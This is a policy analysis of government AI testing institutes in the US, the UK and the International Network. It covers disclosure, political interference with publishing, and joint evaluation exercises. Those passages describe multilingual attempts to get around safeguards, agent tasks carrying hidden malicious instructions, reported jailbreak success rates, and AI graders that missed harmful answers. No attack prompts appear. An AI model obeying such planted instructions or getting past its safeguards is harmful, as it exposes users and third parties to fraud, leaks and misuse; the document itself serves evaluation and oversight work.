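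The American order of June 2026 allows a different sequence. Senator Ted Budd (2026) pointed out in a letter to two White House officials that the director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the classified assessments with developers and researchers. Secrecy has a purpose, since the test may reveal which attacks the agency knows about. But a developer cannot repair a weakness it doesn't know about, so the agency would need to send it at least an unclassified version.

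The public may have to hear about findings on open-weight models much sooner. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment between those dates, which gave defenders a few days' warning. TechInformed reported that Moonshot later released the weights anyway.

### Reports, summaries and system cards

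A full report gives the model version, the tools, the computing budget, the number of attempts and the limits of the test, so another laboratory can repeat the work or dispute its findings. A summary is quicker to read and easier to clear for release, but it may omit the figure its conclusion depends on. For example, the US centre's announcement gave only a ratio for how often DeepSeek's agents obeyed an attacker.

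Many findings reach the public only through the developer's model card or system card, a document that describes a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. According to Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found, and none from the US centre. The article takes this as a sign that the British are better at this work. That may be right, but the centre could also have reported flaws privately that the developers chose not to mention.

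The developer writes the card, so it decides how much to disclose. Suppose testers get past a model's safeguards in 40 of 50 attempts, and in 10 of 50 after a repair. The developer can truthfully write that it has "addressed" the flaw and reduced successful attacks by three quarters. Yet at a success rate of 20%, someone who makes 14 independent attempts has about a 96% chance of getting through at least once. To judge the repair, a reader would need to know both rates and who ran the second test. An institute could insist that any card mentioning its work include these facts, in wording the institute has approved.

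Even this would cover only a fraction of the testing. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the US centre had done more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The centre has published reports on only a few models, most of them Chinese, so American buyers can read more from their government about DeepSeek than about the American models they are more likely to use.

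### What findings have changed

Most of the evidence that institutes' tests improve models comes from institutes and developers, who both benefit if people believe it. The best-supported effect is that developers repair their safeguards. OpenAI fixed flaws that the UK institute had found in GPT-5, and the system cards for later models list more of the institute's discoveries. A developer has little reason to invent flaws in its own product, so outsiders can probably trust that the flaws existed. They have much less evidence about how well the repairs worked.

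The case of Anthropic's model Fable 5 shows how weak that evidence can be. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 after the US government ordered it to suspend access for everyone who was not a US national. The government has not published the order. CIO Dive reported that the ban followed a warning from Amazon, not from an institute, that users could get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon for two weeks and trained an improved classifier, a program that detects and blocks the behaviour in question.

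Anthropic then announced that researchers at the US centre had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is only Anthropic's account, and the centre could hardly confirm or correct it, because a few days before the ban officials had told it to stop publishing its reviews. The account is also hard to reconcile with the ban, because if the centre thought that even the old safeguards were strong, the government must have acted on something other than the centre's judgement.

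Transformer's account supports that inference. The centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, but the outcome depended on a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The government apparently gave the centre's results little weight.

The nearest thing to a delayed release is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), a source said two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer the model only to government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. The US centre then ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, two weeks after news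 of the request.

A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. Either way, the request came before the additional tests, so the test results cannot have caused the delay. The results may have helped to end the delay, but nobody has published them.

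Influence on ministers is harder to trace. The best recent example comes from Britain, where the prime minister, Andy Burnham, set up a cabinet committee on AI on 30 November 2026, with himself as chair. In *英国首相宣布设立人工智能内阁委员会*, written for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Zhang (2026) reports that Burnham had recently spoken to the institute and to the heads of several AI companies, and had concluded that AI research might soon proceed with little or no human involvement. The institute evidently had the prime minister's attention, but its influence cannot be separated from that of the companies, which took part in the same conversations.

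There is no well-documented case in which an institute's finding stopped a release. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 even though the two institutes had found that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting cyberattacks.

Institutes could improve this evidence without revealing any attacks. Each year, an institute could publish how many serious flaws it reported, how many the developers repaired, how many repairs it retested and how many flaws were still open at release. If developers said they had repaired 15 of 20 flaws but allowed retests of only six, readers would know that the other nine repairs had not been independently checked.

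### The US centre under new direction

The US centre lost much of its ability to publish in 2026, after a year of political changes. These began in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The new centre would be industry's main contact in government. It would lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and look for hidden weaknesses and malign influence in foreign AI systems.

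The new mission was less of a break than Lutnick's language suggested, since the centre kept its voluntary agreements and continued to test models for many of the same dangers. Its leadership was less stable. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director, and replaced him within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the department's account that it picked another candidate, Chris Fall, while Burns was still going through the hiring process. But Transformer reported that the White House removed Burns four days into the job, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic.

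Lutnick invited the two White House officials to help manage the centre at about the same time, judging by the dates Reuters reported. In May the department removed a description of the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation.

The centre stopped publishing in June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government implemented the June order. The officials worried that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre was to keep testing for the government. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

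Concern about misuse justifies withholding methods of attack, but the centre's reports on Chinese models had already left most of these out. Budd, a Republican who supported the order's aims, asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers and steer American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

Despite the pause, the centre published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. Fall resigned that month, after three months as director. In August, Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick about what the centre had still not published. Under the administration's own AI plan, the centre was supposed to study Chinese models for censorship and party talking points and publish the results as appropriate, but its latest evaluations no longer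 covered the subject. Khanna asked the department to justify the dismissals and the blocked reports by 1 September.

The centre became CAISSI in October, when "Super Intelligence" was added to its name. This renaming reveals less about the centre than the first one did, because President Trump had ordered the whole executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. The plan to move three senior officials to the White House was more important. So was the request for the centre's staff to report there informally, which the Associated Press reported in November.

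People who fear a loss of independence can point out that the centre's staff now answer to officials with an interest in the success of the administration's AI policy, including one who ordered the pause in publishing. This could lead staff to censor themselves, just as depending on developers could. Nobody has shown that it has, but outsiders have no way to check a centre that rarely publishes.

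The other reading is that the centre had little influence to lose. Transformer wrote in July that nobody in the federal government or at the developers had a legal duty to listen to it, and the White House offices made the important decisions about Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6. Staff who report to those offices may at least be present when such decisions are made. More money could follow, and the centre badly needs it. Its budget this year is about $15 million, counting its regular $10 million and half of a $10 million government loan paid over two years.

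If the centre has gained influence, it should receive more money and a permanent director, and release decisions should start to refer to its tests. If it has lost independence, its unfavourable findings about American models should not become public. ABC News reported in November that the centre still had no permanent head, and that the administration had not explained how it would monitor its September safety pact with developers. The government is also keeping the rules of testing secret. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, it declined to hand over key documents about the framework, despite a September agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them. So far the evidence better fits the reading that the centre has lost independence.

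### The change of name in Britain

Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, four months before the first American change. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, replaced "Safety" with "Security" and announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. It would also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office.

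The institute had done most of its work on security from the start, and it kept its technical staff and went on publishing, though critics could fairly object that a public tester was abandoning work on harms that many people had already experienced. In July 2026, while the US centre was under orders to pause, the AI Security Institute published its own results on the hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Both governments had moved towards national security and away from the word "safety", so the new names cannot explain why the US centre fell largely silent. Officials in Washington directly ordered it to stop, and there is no sign that anyone in London has given the institute a similar order.

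### Three routes from a finding to a decision

In the October speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when the state appointed its first four inspectors. The AI Security Institute has the opposite problem, with over a hundred technical experts but no law that obliges anyone to act on their findings.

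Narayan, the AI minister, promised in that speech to "legislate wherever necessary". A fortnight earlier he had called testing "good but clearly insufficient" (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*), but he was arguing for stronger defences, not new powers over developers. In November, Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered the institute's help with independent evaluations of their models. The business secretary rejected mandatory testing in December. The government's position is that cooperation remains voluntary and a law remains possible.

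One way to connect findings to decisions is to require the institute to report any finding above a certain level of danger to a regulator, which would decide what to do. This is cheap and quick, but neither Britain nor the United States has a regulator with general authority over frontier models, so the report might go to a body with no power to act. The requirement would also make developers more guarded. A narrower duty could cover only serious flaws that are still unfixed on the day of release. Developers could then discuss early versions freely, and would have a good reason to fix those flaws before release.

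A government could instead ask a court to block a release. The judge would hear the developer's side and could demand evidence, whereas nobody outside government could demand it when Washington cut off foreign access to Fable 5. But with 30 days' access, testing could leave only 12 days for both the developer's repair and the hearing, enough at most for a temporary order. In the hospital case, the developer's lawyers would also cite the laboratory's own caveats about the undefended network and last year's model to challenge its evidence. A judge might well refuse, so this route suits only extreme and well-measured dangers. A court order is also useless once a developer has published a model's weights.

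The third route obliges the government to respond by a deadline. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, cannot order anyone to adopt its recommendations. But when it sends one to the transportation secretary, the law gives the secretary 90 days to reply in writing and explain any refusal. An AI institute could have the same right to a reply, with a shorter deadline, perhaps 14 days for a finding about an unreleased model. The minister could still reject the advice but would have to explain why in writing, so a later inquiry would know who had decided what.

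The response deadline is the best place to start, because it works with voluntary testing and needs no new regulator. A country could add the narrow duty to notify once it has a regulator with suitable powers, and use the courts only in emergencies.

American lawmakers have mostly worked on the centre itself. Transformer describes two proposals from the summer of 2026. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million for the centre, move it out of NIST and have it license private auditors. Frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could disregard its recommendations. The more modest AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre's existing tasks into law, raise its funding to $20 million and commission a study of whether it should leave NIST. Neither proposal would ensure that a bad test result led to a decision. By mid-September, some House Democrats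 wanted the Speaker to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

### Protecting the findings

The American case shows that an institute needs its tasks set in law before a dispute begins. No statute sets out the US centre's tasks, so a cabinet secretary could rewrite its mission in a press release. A law would make such changes slower and more public, and Transformer adds that the stability might attract staff.

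South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, allows the science minister to run an AI safety institute and lists its tasks, including analysing risks and researching evaluation methods. But the Act doesn't require the minister to run the institute, so a later minister could let it shrink. The list of tasks also doesn't give the institute a right to publish its results. A stronger law would require the government to maintain the institute and would list reporting among the institute's duties.

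Fixed terms protect directors from dismissal over an unwelcome finding, but only if the government respects those terms. The FBI director has a ten-year term, but President Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017 after less than four years. It would also help to require the government to give the legislature written reasons for any early dismissal. Such a rule would have forced the department to choose one public explanation for what happened to Burns.

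A government can put pressure on an institute through its funding, which is less visible than dismissing people. A third of the US centre's funds this year comes from the loan, so its managers have to seek new money almost as soon as they have hired anyone. Funding for four or five years, as Australia and Canada have promised, would let an institute publish an awkward report without facing a budget negotiation the following month. That protection is weaker if the government can cut the later years' funding at will.

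A written right to publish would have mattered most in June. Under it, the institute's director would decide what to publish, and security agencies would have perhaps 30 days to object to particular passages and give their reasons. If an objection held, the institute would remove the passage, mark the gap and publish the rest. A parliamentary committee with security clearance could settle disputes. If ministers argued that they need the last word because they answer for national security, they could keep it for the disputed passages, as long as they could not suppress a whole report or delay it indefinitely.

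The British institute has published freely, but it has no publicly known guarantee of this kind. A future minister could therefore stop its reports as easily as American officials paused the centre's.

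## Testing jointly with institutes abroad

Testing jointly with partners abroad gives an institute some political protection as well as technical help, because a government that can stop its own institute from publishing a finding cannot stop a foreign partner from publishing the same finding.

Joint testing lets a new laboratory run tests that an older one has already debugged. Partners can also help each other test in more languages. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training can weaken when users write in languages other than English or mix several in one prompt. A laboratory needs native speakers to measure how serious this weakness is, even though an attacker can exploit it with only a translation program.

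A partner can also catch mistakes. If two laboratories give the same model the same test and get success rates of 18% and 60%, their tools, settings or grading must differ, which neither would have noticed alone. Britain and the United States have worked together most closely on particular models. Hersey (2024) reported in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* that their institutes had jointly tested an Anthropic model. The two institutes also assessed Kimi K3 together in July 2026.

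### What blocks sharing

Secrecy is the most obvious barrier to joint testing, since the United States can share the results of classified tests more easily with a close intelligence ally than with a large group of countries. Developers' contracts are another barrier, because an institute that receives an unreleased model cannot share it with a partner unless the developer agrees.

Rivalry affects allies as well as opponents. The White House's request in September 2026 kept new American models from British testers, and CAISI's published mandate includes working to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards" (SI is super intelligence). Other countries therefore have reason to check whom an American proposal for a shared test method favours, even if the method is technically excellent.

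These barriers help to explain which models the institutes have tested jointly. With one exception, the models were open-weight, so nobody had to share a developer's secrets. In the two larger exercises, the institutes also did not disclose which model got which score. Keeping this private made cooperation easier, but it means a government cannot use the results to choose a model.

### The International Network

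The International Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. India has an institute but is not a member. Pralle and colleagues write that Germany intends DE-AISI to join, and they cite its joint statements with Britain and France.

Until December 2025 the group was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego, its members adopted the present name and made the UK coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. They promised to focus on the science of measurement. They dropped the word "safety" from the name, as the institutes in London and Washington had done, but the group's emphasis changed less, since its earlier joint exercises had also been mainly about test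 methods.

In 2026 the network produced guidance and discussion papers. Its members met in Seoul in July and completed their first best-practice document, and AISI wrote that agents would get particular attention next. The network does not seem to have run a fourth joint exercise. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied every member's role in the first three and found no later one.

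Two members, Singapore AISI and Korea AISI, have continued on their own. In January, their *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reported on a bilateral exercise. A later paper by the two institutes (2026) describes 12 routine tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival, in which an agent might reveal a password or send internal information to an outsider. The institutes agreed on the agent's main features beforehand, which larger groups have found difficult.

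The United States still takes part, though less than it did. It helped to lead the first exercise but missed the third. It then hosted the San Diego meeting, and CAISI (2026) said in February that it would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" and for rigorous measurement. The July guidance lists the country as a member and draws heavily on a NIST draft. There is no public sign that the United States has left the network, but there is little evidence of what it has done there since the summer.

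### The three joint exercises

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise, a small pilot, in November 2024. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, calls it a "proof-of-concept". According to Korea AISI, the institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. They learned that they could test across languages but first had to align their methods.

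The second exercise, in February 2025, mainly tested safeguards in ten languages, with a separate part on cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the multilingual part. Nine members took part in it, and the United States is not listed among them. The test used over 6,000 translated prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. Singapore ran them on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2.

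Native speakers judged 85% of one model's answers acceptable, on average, and 74% of the other's. Answers were slightly worse in most languages than in English, and safeguards were weakest against users who deliberately tried to get around them. The Japanese team found that such attempts succeeded against one model 64% of the time in Japanese and 26% in English. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, by about 8 and 14 percentage points.

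The third exercise, on agents, ended in July 2025, and the network published the results at its meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission. All the members except the United States took part. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two parts, one led by Singapore and the other by Britain.

Singapore's part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents, one based on a large closed model and the other on a smaller open-weight one, received 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless but contained a hidden malicious instruction or were easy to carry out carelessly. One example was posting a file of messages that included a password. The agents passed 46% and 23% of the tasks on average, respectively. These figures understate how safe the agents were, because failing a harmless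 task for technical reasons could also count as failing the safety test.

For the British part, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open-weight models, E and F, on 119 hacking challenges, normally with ten attempts at each. In one set of runs, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts at the 79 easier challenges and Model F in 56.5%. On the 40 professional-level challenges, both succeeded in only about one attempt in ten. The software for the harder set came from the US centre, which had not joined the exercise.

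### How settings, translation and grading changed the results

Grading caused some of the largest differences. In the multilingual exercise, an AI model graded the answers and people then checked them. The people and the model disagreed on 19% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. Often the model had accepted an answer that opened with a warning but still gave the harmful information.

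The Japanese team published detailed counts for one set of 400 prompts. People judged 81 of the first model's answers unacceptable, but the AI grader caught only 41 of these. An institute that relied on automated grading would have reported a failure rate of 10% instead of 20% for the first model, and 3% instead of 7.5% for the second.

Disagreement was higher in the agent exercise, at 15% to 41% depending on the language and the grader. Agents' work is harder to judge, but the increase may also be partly due to better procedure. Annotators in the earlier exercise could see the AI grader's verdict, but in the agent exercise the organisers kept it off the main marking sheet.

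People also disagree with each other. Canadian staff who marked answers in Cantonese had a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, which was supposed to test respect for copyright. The poem's copyright had already expired in Canada, so helping the user was legal there. Translating such a prompt correctly is not enough, because copyright law differs between countries.

Translation can also make a model look safer than it is. In the agent exercise, the smaller model's pass rate on the sensitive-information tests was about eight percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian testers concluded that the model was probably just worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi and at operating the translated tools. They expect such models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

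Temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, had a large effect on one of the hacking models. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on the easier challenges fell by about 39%, while Model F's barely changed. Model E was ahead at a temperature of 1.0, but a laboratory that had tested only at 1.15 would probably have ranked Model F first. Seah and colleagues suggest that other settings, which limited the randomness of Model F's output, kept its score steady. The summary of their report mistakenly swaps the two models' names, which could mislead anyone who reads only the summary.

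Some changes to the test setup mattered less than expected. Removing one of the agents' tools or rewording their instructions had no significant effect on success, and the agents solved almost no additional challenges when their computing budget was doubled from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens. But the two models tested were fairly weak, and a stronger one might use the extra budget well, as Mythos Preview seemed to do in the British tests of 2026.

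Ordinary errors in the tests also affected the results. The instructions for one challenge gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" when it was really "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Because the institutes used the same test, comparing their scores would not have revealed the error, and someone had to read the logs to find it.

### Where the institutes agree and disagree

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, an account of the San Diego meeting, lists eight points of agreement. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, and choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use. They should check for faults, for example by reading logs, and report uncertainty. Reports should describe each test separately, give enough detail for others to repeat it, and present the main findings in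 terms a non-specialist can understand. Tests should take account of different languages and cultures.

Few evaluators would object to any of this. The five questions that the members and industry left open are harder:

- Should every test start from a theory of how the model could cause harm? Some evaluators do this, but tests on public benchmarks often don't.
- What should come first when money, staff and time are short? The French institute later recommended asking which decision a test will inform, and what result would change it.
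- How much should evaluators publish? Canada's institute has since argued for as much openness as possible, except about dangerous test material and ways around safeguards.
- How flexible should a standard report template be?
- How should laboratories test a complete product, with its tools and filters, instead of the model alone? Singapore's institute has proposed an approach that combines realistic test environments with automated and human grading.

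*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the July guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, turns some of the agreement into instructions. Laboratories that compare models should always grade them the same way, but need not give them identical prompts if the aim is to find each model's best performance. They should record the exact model version, the settings and the company that hosts the model, because the same model can produce different results on different hosts.

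The guidance suggests, as a rule of thumb, adjusting prompts on 70% to 80% of the questions and keeping the rest for the final test. This works well for a large benchmark, but the agent exercise had 156 tasks, so only 31 to 47 would remain for the final score. If a model passed half of 40 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its pass rate would run from about 35% to 65%.

It covers only automated tests that someone else has already built. It leaves out safeguards, agents, studies of how much a model helps people, and the interpretation of results. Agreement is still weakest in these areas, although a security institute most needs shared methods for them.

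### Specialise or test everything at home

Kenya's contribution to the agent exercise shows why a small laboratory might cover one niche and rely on partners for the rest. The Kenyan staff wrote ten fraud tasks, some involving M-Pesa, a mobile payment service widely used there. Testers in London would probably not have thought of these scams. If every member wrote tests for the risks it knows best, they would all have a much better collection than any could build alone. A country can start taking part before it has an institute. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes Australia's part in this exercise, which came four months before the country announced its institute.

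One argument against specialising is that a country may end up supplying material for other countries' tests. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote tasks, but Singapore ran them and provided the scoring method, and there is no record that Kenya ran a model in any of the three exercises. The same was true of Canada, a richer country, so money does not fully explain how the work was divided. We cannot tell from the records whether the two countries wanted a larger role.

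The argument is stronger for national security. A partner may lose access to a model, as Britain did in September, or be ordered to stop publishing, as the US centre was in June. It may also find it awkward to criticise its own country's developers. Even an honest partner will test for the dangers that worry its own government, which may not include an attack on another country's power grid.

Both arguments are right about some tests, so a laboratory should choose test by test:

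| Test | Who should run it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| General ability on public benchmarks | A partner | Others can easily repeat it |
| Safeguards in a particular language | A country where people speak it | It needs native speakers and local law |
| Attacks on widely used software | A partner, with a repeat of some runs at home | The same weakness affects many countries |
| Attacks on national infrastructure | The country itself | A partner lacks the details, and sharing them is risky |
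| Help with weapons, using secret questions | The country itself, or a close ally | Few countries have the experts |
| AI that the government plans to buy | The country itself | The tools and filters differ from those abroad |

A small laboratory can check a partner's result for serious errors with fewer attempts than the partner made. Suppose a partner reports that a model succeeded in 30 of 100 attempts, and the laboratory makes 20 attempts of its own. If the true success rate were 30% and the attempts were independent, the chance of 20 failures would be less than one in a thousand, so 20 failures would point to a serious error or a difference in settings. Twenty attempts could not reliably distinguish a rate of 30% from one of 20%, but a minister's decision will seldom depend on that difference.

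To make such checks, the small laboratory needs the partner's tasks, settings and logs, as well as its own access to the model. It should ask for copies of the tasks, settings and logs when the partner shares a result, because the partner's government may later refuse to share them.
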